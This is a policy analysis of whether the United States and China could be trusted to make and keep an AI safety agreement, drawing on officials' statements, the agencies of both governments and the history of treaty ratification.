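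This is more evidence than Trump gave, but the cases are of different kinds. Thousands of companies and local officials can copy foreign technology, so a central government that sincerely wanted to stop them might still fail. Building a military runway on an artificial island, by contrast, requires the state's approval. Navarro attributes both to national character ("It's who they are"), which doesn't help an analyst work out which AI promises China would keep. He also said that Xi had promised to give Iran no more weapons, and that he was watching the land routes because he did not necessarily expect Xi to comply. This doubt is more useful because other people can watch those routes too. Navarro has long campaigned for tariffs on China, and his case for them would be weaker if China kept its word.

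In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Bessent said that the United States and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that the AI dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times reported. He gave no verdict on China's reliability, but he was due to travel there the following week and had reason to avoid calling his hosts unreliable. An analyst who took any one of these statements as Bessent's settled view of China would have reached a different conclusion depending on the month.

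### Talk, but don't sign

Shortly before the Beijing summit, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets and limited government, published *AI Dialogue with China*. The institute supports talks, a crisis channel and voluntary norms, but opposes any enforceable limit, arguing that it would bind only the side that honours it. It cites two treaties. Japan openly left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The institute argues that an AI agreement would face both dangers, because nobody can measure a model's capability as inspectors once measured a warship's tonnage, and a research programme that cheats looks the same as one that complies.

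The argument is about political will and the chance of catching a government that cheats. The two treaties the institute cites are not quite as discouraging as it suggests. Japan's notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty took effect only at the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning, and the Japanese naval staff's opposition in 1930 had warned them earlier. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so it shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance, but it is poor evidence about an agreement with inspectors. The institute also chose two treaties that failed, without counting those that held.

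The claim that AI has no equivalent of tonnage also conflicts with testimony from another opponent of helping China. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. If governments can control chips, they can at least roughly count them. Negotiators could start with that count, although it would have gaps because smugglers move chips and companies rent computing power in other countries, and it would not show what the chips were computing.

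Other think tanks share much of the institute's pessimism but recommend a different approach. The Center for American Progress expected no treaty from the September dialogue and acknowledged the lack of trust. It still wanted the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, because refusing to try seemed more foolish than trying. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. All three organisations favour talks, but they disagree about whether governments could ever develop reliable checks. A technical trial might settle that question, but statements cannot.

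### What the laboratories say

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down the improvement of its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and speed limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The quoted phrase expresses doubt but does not specify the reason for it. China might not want to slow down, might not be able to make its companies slow down, or might slow them down without being able to prove it. Amodei does mention the difficulty of verifying compliance.

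He proposes the evaluators to address that difficulty within a company. They would have roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. For the two governments to use this method on each other, Chinese and American companies would have to admit evaluators whom the other country's government trusts. Even then, the evaluators would learn whether a company was obeying, but not whether its government would punish it if it stopped. Judging a government would also require other evidence, such as how often regulators have penalised companies the state depends on.

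Amodei's most quoted claim about China, that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", is about the stakes rather than China's reliability, but it still affects the decision to sign. By the arithmetic in the first section, a government that would lose nine times as much from being cheated as it would gain from a working agreement needs more than a 90% chance that the other side will comply. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the claim "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A short lead in one type of model would justify a much smaller ratio of loss to gain than a permanent military advantage would.

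*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls on Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei praises the incident channel and rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build the technology first. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in this combination because Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones, export controls make it harder for their developers to compete, and a general slowdown hurts a company near the front less than one trying to catch up. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had also filed a draft for a stock market listing in June. These interests don't make Amodei wrong, and part of his plan goes against them, since Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators before its rivals did. His views on chip sales deserve more skepticism than his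 willingness to let outsiders inspect Anthropic.

Leaders of competing laboratories supported the plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. After Trump refused to slow down, Altman replied that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. A laboratory leader can support slowing down and still expect China to cheat, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what the three men think of Beijing.

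In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 laboratory employees signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. They treated a rival's reliability as partly a technical problem, which engineers could work on before the parties had to trust each other. Anthropic, quoted in an article by the Council on Foreign Relations, said that a meaningful pause would also need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree to it. On that view, an assessor has to ask about the laboratories' consent as well as their government's.

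### Beijing's replies

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's September essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC13 Houston's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Both statements were claims about American will, namely that Washington's real aim is to hold China back. The newspaper had evidence for this in the essay. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

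Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power. Her question concerns what China would gain, so an American negotiator could answer it with better terms. A suspicion that the next president will abandon the deal would be harder to answer. Beijing had grounds for that suspicion, because the dialogue that began in Geneva under Biden lapsed for two years.

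The harsh words were a poor guide to what China would do. Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, and a reader who believed this might have concluded that Xi had ruled out cooperation. But less than two weeks after the editorial, Xi's government agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel.

Two other Chinese statements from that month are more revealing, because they concern China's own companies and institutions. The FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. China's commerce ministry defended the companies, calling the accusation groundless and saying that many AI companies used the technique. If it had said it could not control them, that would have been some evidence of weak enforcement, though a government can also feign weakness.

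The other statement came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In an article published the day after Amodei's essay, he accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder others, and called for "accelerating the establishment of a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". His call to speed up the work implies that the system isn't finished. Governments rarely admit gaps in their own capacity, so this is better evidence than Guo's remark. But Chen's ministry would probably gain powers and staff from such a system, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large.

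### What would count against each claim

Most of these claims can be restated so that evidence could contradict them.

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: China has "no guardrails" | Enforcement, if he meant that no rule slows its companies | An advanced Chinese model that regulators held back or changed |
| Navarro: China breaks its promises | Will | Several promises that China kept at real cost to itself |
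| R Street Institute: a hidden AI programme looks like an honest one | Chance of catching a cheat | Trials in which inspectors regularly find a training run that another team has hidden |
| Global Times: American safety plans are meant to contain China | Will | A US offer to limit American companies as strictly as Chinese ones |
| Chen: China needs to build its AI risk system faster | Domestic capacity | A working system that already detects and stops dangerous incidents |

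None of the five is about approval at home. People who accuse a foreign government of bad faith tend to assume that it could deliver if it wanted to. That assumption is plainly wrong for the United States, where a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In his CBS interview, Trump came closest to the subject when Douthat asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety and he answered "absolutely", by Lautier's account. The answer is mildly encouraging, because a treaty would need votes from both parties. But he gave it three days after his party lost both houses of Congress, and working with Democrats on domestic safety rules would be much easier for him than asking Republican senators to accept a treaty with China.

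## Evidence from institutions: who could carry out an AI agreement

Even a government that intends to keep an AI agreement needs people who can test models and people with the authority to order a company to stop. An analyst can look for these people in laws, budgets and lists of appointments, which are better evidence on this point than what officials say about each other.

Which agencies a government needs depends on what it has agreed to do. Suppose the two governments promise to test every advanced model before release and to hold back any that could help an amateur shut down a power grid. Engineers have to run the tests. Security officials have to judge how dangerous a result is, because they know what attackers can already do. Economic officials have to weigh the cost of delaying an industry the country depends on. Diplomats have to agree on a common threshold with the other side, and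 someone with the leader's backing has to settle disagreements among these groups.

These jobs correspond to the five functions in Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), a study of how Washington and Beijing govern AI: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and political authorisation. For each function, an analyst can ask who has the legal power to perform it, who has the expertise, and whom the leader listens to. If one office has all three, or several offices that work together have them between them, the government can probably perform that function.

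In both capitals, the people who know how to evaluate advanced models and the people with authority to act are mostly in different offices, which the study calls the "expertise-authority gap". As a result, no one has to listen when a tester warns of a dangerous model, and an official who could act on the warning cannot tell whether it is right.

### The American agencies

The largest group of model testers in the US government works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But CAISI cannot require a company to submit a model, and if it finds one dangerous, it can only recommend that the company delay the release.

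CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Department of War. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the standards institute is now also acting director. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, and it had not resumed by November.

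CAISI still does technical work. In October, the company Scale AI released a 600-question chemistry test that it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The test covers knowledge that could be used for ordinary research or for weapons. Scale ran about 30 advanced models through it, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Two governments that wanted to exchange testing methods could start with a test like this.

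Two other parts of the government also have expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and defends sensitive networks, knows a great deal about cyber operations, and its director also heads the military's Cyber Command. The Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in deciding how and when companies release models, but thinks an intelligence agency is unlikely to join early talks with China.

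The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. According to the study, no other part of the government has regularly run classified evaluations of advanced models. The study suggests that these weapons may be one of the easier subjects to start with, because neither the United States nor China wants third parties to acquire them.

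The Commerce Department has firmer legal powers because it controls exports. This year it used them to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, on the grounds that foreign adversaries might bypass the model's safeguards. So the US government can restrict a finished American model under existing law, although it did so to keep the model away from foreigners, not because it considered the model unsafe for everyone.

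### What could oblige a laboratory to stop a training run

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up the first federal system for classified testing of advanced AI models. Security agencies, working with CAISI, are to design a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Trump signed order to promote advanced AI innovation and security* (2026).

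All the sharing is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences, advance clearance or permits for developing or distributing models, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. A company could refuse to share its model and release it the next day without breaking the order.

The order's history also shows who influences Trump. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after concerns from David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March. BGR calls the signed version "scaled-back", but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico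 had published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump rejected, Sacks delayed the order by twelve days and changed little, but if it was a later one, he may have weakened the policy. In either case, a foreign analyst who looked only at current officeholders would have overlooked him.

The second measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, is an agreement between Trump and the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would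 monitor compliance.

Neither document would oblige a laboratory to stop a training run. Export law does not obviously do so either, because it governs who may receive a technology, and a company could keep foreigners away from a model while continuing to train it. The Biden administration came somewhat closer in 2023, when it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report very large runs. It did not require them to stop any runs, and Trump revoked the order that imposed the reporting requirement on his first day back in office.

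A president can still put pressure on a company, as Trump says his Justice Department did. But if the United States promised China that it would cap training runs, the administration would probably need a new law or an untested use of emergency powers, which the companies could challenge in court. An agreement to exchange testing methods would not require a new law or emergency powers.

### The American map in November 2026

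Several parts of the Asia Society's June map were out of date by the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

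The Force narrows part of the gap, because the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and the official who runs the dialogue with China now share a body close to the president. But it adds little expertise. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes careers in law, business and investment, and none of the four leaders has a background in testing models. The announcement also did not give the Force power over a company's training runs.

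STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. If that period began with the announcement, the recommendations are due in early February 2027. The Force is also expected to examine how companies report AI breaches and other incidents, and the incident channel with China depends on that reporting.

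CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a less certain place in the government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more money. Both could happen, in which case a Chinese negotiator would face an American testing body with more influence but less credible results. In June, a House committee voted to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

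Bessent leads the dialogue with China, but the Treasury has little experience with AI, and the study warned in June that his small staff would be stretched. He also does not run the chip controls, China's main grievance, which the Commerce Department tightened further on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the controls but afterwards played down those differences. The Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of Trump's team. But the article also reports that Bessent's own department helped draft the latest restrictions, so officials in Beijing could easily be wrong to assume that the department is as friendly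 as he is.

| Function | Who has legal power | Who has expertise | Who has Trump's ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Nobody can demand a model | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories; the companies | The White House office that CAISI now reports to, perhaps |
| Security review | NSA and other agencies, for models that companies volunteer | NSA on cyber; Energy Department on nuclear weapons | Clayton |
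| Industrial policy | Commerce Department, through export controls | Commerce Department | Lutnick, Bessent, Sacks |
| Diplomacy | State Department and Treasury, as the president directs | State Department's arms control bureau, but not on testing models | Bessent |
| Political authorisation | The president; Congress, for new duties on companies | Advisers to both | Wiles, Vance, Clayton |

### The Chinese agencies

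China, unlike the United States, has a regulator that can keep a model off the public market. Developers of large language models must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a service to the public. The agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, and his officials mostly look for politically unacceptable content. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) is an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai in July. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with much less attention to models that could help someone make a weapon.

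The Cyberspace Administration therefore has authority to block a release but has mostly used it for a different purpose. Its power over training is also doubtful, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. Under the published rules, a Chinese laboratory would have no more obligation than an American one to stop training a model that might become dangerous. Chinese officials can also press a company informally to stop, though how reliably they do so has to be judged from the enforcement record.

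Other bodies would matter more under other agreements. A cap on computing power would probably involve the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body that coordinates investment in data centres, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which handles industrial policy and technical standards. Reports of AI-enabled hacking would involve the Ministry of Public Security, which regulates companies' network security, and the Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence.

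China's armed forces have a separate chain of command under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Since 2018, the commission's technology arm has run small groups to watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users, in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. A civilian minister could promise that a company would report its training runs and still have no say over what the military did with the resulting model.

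Party commissions sit above the ministries, coordinate their work and give senior party leaders influence over it. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, has positions on the national security commission and on the cyberspace commission, which oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, helps steer state AI and chip programmes through the science and technology commission. Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, is responsible for industry. The Asia Society says Xi has deliberately balanced these portfolios instead of putting one person in charge of all of AI. As a result, only Xi can settle a serious dispute among these officials.

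Much of China's expertise in testing AI models is outside the government itself. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo considers the laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, but found little public evidence that it has legal authority to inspect an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also trains its own models, which compete with those it would evaluate.

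### A network instead of an agency

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's version of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources and found that CnAISDA was a coalition of existing bodies whose main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. CnAISDA did no testing of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

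Some of the association's members do test models, among them the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Their tests range from checking for content that embarrasses the government to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and his co-authors judged the association's claims of government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. Its members include people Chinese leaders know well, such as Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

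A meeting between CAISI and CnAISDA would therefore bring together a US agency and a Chinese network that cannot commit its own members, let alone the Chinese government. By July, Triolo had come to think that foreigners asking where China's AI safety institute was were probably asking the wrong question. He argues that the Chinese government often spreads responsibility for a strategic technology over several bodies, and that the members of this network were becoming more specialised, with Shanghai building test systems and Beijing institutes working out which risks to test for. This specialisation answers the complaint that China has too little expertise, but it gives no one the power to stop a company. Triolo says the remaining challenge is to combine these strengths into a trusted national evaluator.

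### Why Chinese diplomats may not control the bodies that matter

The foreign ministry represents China in most AI talks, but according to the Asia Society it lacks the technical skill, rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI at home. It depends heavily on outside institutes for expertise, especially those at Tsinghua. The commerce ministry has more direct influence because it administers export controls, although the planning commission or another higher-ranking body can take over a sensitive case. A diplomat from either ministry could agree in good faith to share test results, but the agency holding them could then refuse.

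China's choice of He Lifeng to lead the AI talks reduced this problem. He is a member of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, and according to the Asia Society study, his network retains influence inside the planning commission. He should therefore be better placed than a foreign ministry official to carry out commitments on data centres or investment.

His portfolio does not include the Cyberspace Administration, the security ministries or the armed forces. Who is in his delegation would help show how far he can speak for them. If their officials attend regularly and answer questions about their own work, he has probably secured at least some of their cooperation. According to the study, the presence of Zeng Yi, a respected safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, would suggest that Beijing wanted a technical discussion.

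| Function | Who has legal power | Who has expertise | Who has Xi's ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Cyberspace Administration, for public services | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other CnAISDA members | Cai |
| Security review | Ministries of public security and state security; the armed forces for their own systems | Research institutes linked to them | Cai; military leaders |
| Industrial policy | Planning commission and industry ministry | The same bodies, mainly on chips and data centres | Ding, He, Zhang |
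| Diplomacy | Foreign and commerce ministries | Tsinghua and other institutes | He |
| Political authorisation | Xi and the party leadership | Advisers and party commissions | Cai, Ding |

The last column is less certain for China than for the United States because American officials leak their disagreements to newspapers, while for China the study infers influence largely from a person's rank and seats on commissions.

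### Why the Geneva channel lapsed

The study also cites weak institutions to explain why the Geneva talks of May 2024 led to nothing lasting. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. According to the study, although the two countries' leaders had endorsed the talks, the channel did not survive the change of US president primarily because these generalists did not come from institutions with technical skill and authority over advanced models.

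Mistrust is the obvious rival explanation. Graylin called it "the binding constraint" after his conversations in Shanghai, where Chinese participants said they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. They had a reason to stress American unreliability, because they most often asked the United States to prove its good faith by removing Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists.

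Talks resumed in 2026 because Trump and Xi wanted them to, even though CAISI was losing directors at the time. If weak institutions had been the main obstacle, talks would probably have resumed only after the institutions had grown stronger. The US-China military hotline is further evidence against the study's explanation. China suspended it over Taiwan even though it connected two defence establishments with plenty of staff and authority.

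Mistrust alone doesn't prevent cooperation. Graylin cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules to keep their warships from colliding or provoking each other. Neither side trusted the other, but their navies commanded the ships and understood the dangers. AI has no equivalent institution on either side, because companies run the models and the officials who understand them best have little authority.

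The study dates the channel's failure to the change of president, but Biden had eight months left in office after the Geneva talks, and no second round took place in that time. Its evidence is the official record of who led the delegations, which shows who attended but not what effect that had. Interviews with the participants could show whether anyone left with follow-up work to do.

The channel most likely ended for political reasons, since Trump had little incentive to continue his predecessor's talks. Weak institutions help explain why the Geneva talks had produced so little for him to inherit. The study's broader claim is more modest and easier to accept. It treats mistrust as fundamental and argues only that leaders who want to cooperate may fail if they lack agencies to carry out the work, a claim the new dialogue tests.

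### Where the method can mislead

Organisation charts and statutes show who has formal power, which may differ from what happens in practice. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced AI models. But the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin during his visit that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. He could not tell whether officials had yet to inform the laboratories, were still arguing among themselves, or had a narrower restriction in mind. An analyst without his access, working from an organisation chart, would have little chance of finding out.

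Leaders can also reorganize government agencies quickly. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, and Xi could put one official in charge of AI safety with as little notice. An assessment should therefore be dated and should separate what a leader can change in a day from what takes years. Trump could order the NSA tomorrow to share its results with CAISI, but neither he nor Xi could assemble several hundred experienced model testers by the end of the month.

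The lack of an agency also doesn't prove that a government is unable to create one. China set up a National Data Administration in 2023 when its leaders wanted a national market in data. They have created no comparable body for dangerous AI models, but this may only mean that they care more about other things. Graylin found that Chinese regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A local official who delayed a promising model would gain on none of these except perhaps social stability. CAISI's budget is also a choice, since Congress could match the British figure for about $70 million more a year.

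If a government lacks the skill to test models, its promise to do so will probably fail at first, however much its leader wants to keep it. If it has only given AI low priority, an accident or a good enough offer from its negotiating partner could change that within months. An analyst who took the empty space on the chart as a sign of incapacity would then advise against an agreement that the government could have learned to keep.

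## Evidence from ratification records: what happened to agreements after signature

After leaders sign an agreement, the decision whether to ratify it often passes to people who took no part in the talks. Public roll-call votes, committee reports and treaty registers show what those people did with hundreds of agreements. An assessor can use these records to learn which signs came before past failures. The records are less useful for estimating how likely the next failure is, because governments choose which agreements to sign.

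### The American routes

A US president can commit the country in several ways, and the choice determines who can stop him.

| Route | Approval needed | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | By giving the notice the treaty requires; presidents have done this without asking the Senate |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Probably by giving notice abroad, but only Congress can repeal the law that carries it out |
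| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | None | By announcing it, or by simply stopping |

In the United States, the president, rather than the Senate, ratifies treaties, but only after the Senate consents. Mulligan (2023), in the Congressional Research Service guide *International Law and Agreements*, explains that the Senate can attach conditions to its consent and that the president cannot ratify without accepting them. If a condition changes what the United States owes, the other country has to accept it too, so a foreign government may be asked to agree to different terms from the ones it signed.

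Mulligan also reports an estimate that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements. His footnote cites a 2018 law review article by Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith and a 2001 study that the same research service prepared for the U.S. Senate. According to Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval*, the United States entered into 759 treaties and 13,016 published executive agreements from 1940 to 1989, so executive agreements made up 94% of the total.

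These figures do not mean that an AI agreement has a 90% chance of avoiding the Senate, because they count a postal arrangement and a nuclear arms treaty equally, and most of the executive agreements rested on authority that Congress or an earlier treaty had already given. They also leave out non-binding political commitments such as the Lima statement, some of which the executive branch has had to report to Congress since September 2023.

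Important agreements sometimes bypass Congress. On 19 November 2026 the Danish parliament voted 109–0 for a defence agreement with the United States over Greenland, whose parliament had approved it two weeks earlier. According to Libnanews' *Greenland* (2026), the Danish parliament said the US president could conclude the agreement without a vote in Congress.

Senate approval of a treaty gives limited protection against withdrawal by a later president. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, by 88 to 2 in 1972. President George W. Bush left it in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, without asking the Senate. President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, by announcing it in a speech. Six months' notice is useful, but an AI company could complete a large training run in that time.

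### Approval in China

China's constitution gives the decision to ratify or abandon treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that passes laws between the full congress's yearly sessions. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, ministries send agreements to the State Council, China's cabinet, which reviews them and must submit the weightier ones to the Standing Committee, such as those that settle borders or conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council can approve many others itself. A promise to exchange testing methods would probably never reach the Standing Committee, but a cap on companies' training runs might, because it would probably require a change in the law.

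The party leadership makes the real decision earlier, in discussions it does not publish. Ministers do not put forward an important agreement that the leadership opposes. The Standing Committee can still surprise the leadership on domestic matters. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law that prepared the way for a fuel tax fell one vote short because many members abstained, though it passed six months later. No treaty is publicly known to have failed a Standing Committee vote.

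When China fails to ratify an agreement, the cause lies earlier in the process than the Standing Committee's vote. An analyst who gives a 99% probability that the committee would approve an AI agreement has therefore said very little about whether China would ratify it. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, on the same day as the United States, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in October 1998, but has ratified neither.

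The more useful signs are whether the State Council submits the agreement for ratification and whether ministries begin to change the rules it conflicts with. A long delay after signature is the closest Chinese equivalent to a legislature voting an agreement down, but outsiders will find it hard to interpret. China may have left the test ban treaty unratified because its armed forces object, or because it sees no reason to ratify before the United States does.

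### Kyoto: a warning before signature

On 25 July 1997, during negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It stated that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that required cuts from rich countries unless developing countries also accepted commitments for the same period. The protocol adopted that December required cuts only from rich countries. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

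European governments evidently thought the United States might still take part. They had made concessions to keep it in, including on emissions trading, which many of them disliked. They were still negotiating details with US officials in November 2000, and Bush's decision dismayed them. But President Bill Clinton had said he would wait for "meaningful participation" by major developing countries, so ratification would have required either China and India to accept limits or the senators to give way.

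The resolution's main condition was easy to check against the finished text, which did not meet it. A European diplomat could still have dismissed the resolution as a bargaining move, because it bound nobody and some of the 95 senators may well have been holding out for a better deal, as legislators do in Humphreys's model. But even if the five senators who had not voted all supported the protocol, 62 of the 95 would have had to abandon their condition to reach 67 votes.

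### The test ban: a vote its supporters asked for

President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. In 1995, states without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, partly because the nuclear powers promised to complete a test ban by 1996. These states expected the United States to join the ban and could not reverse the extension when it did not ratify the treaty.

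Some signs were encouraging. The Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and polls found that about four in five Americans supported a test ban. But Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to hold hearings on the test ban treaty. He said he wanted to deal first with the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the ABM Treaty.

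In the summer of 1999, all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, unexpectedly offered a vote within days, and the Democrats accepted. By then Jon Kyl, a Republican opponent of the treaty, had quietly collected more than the 34 votes needed to defeat it. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany published a joint appeal to the Senate five days before the vote, so they knew by then that the treaty was in trouble. A group of 62 senators asked for a postponement, but a few Republicans insisted on going ahead. On 13 October only four Republicans voted for the treaty, which received 48 of the 67 votes it needed.

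The treaty's supporters had misread their own Senate, which is the danger Iida described. A foreign embassy would have been very unlikely to obtain Kyl's list, but it could have noticed that the committee had held no hearings. The lack of hearings was stronger evidence than the polls, because Helms could block the treaty even if the public supported it.

### SALT II: kept without ratification

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, in June 1979. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko warned that Senate amendments would end the negotiations. Soviet leaders thus feared that the Senate would change the text, but they still expected it to vote on the treaty.

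There were reasons to be more doubtful that the United States would ratify SALT II. It had signed two treaties with the Soviet Union on nuclear explosions, in 1974 and 1976, and had ratified neither. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee supported SALT II by only nine votes to six. The same level of support in the full Senate would have produced 60 votes, short of the two-thirds required. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the following month, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, which it never voted on.

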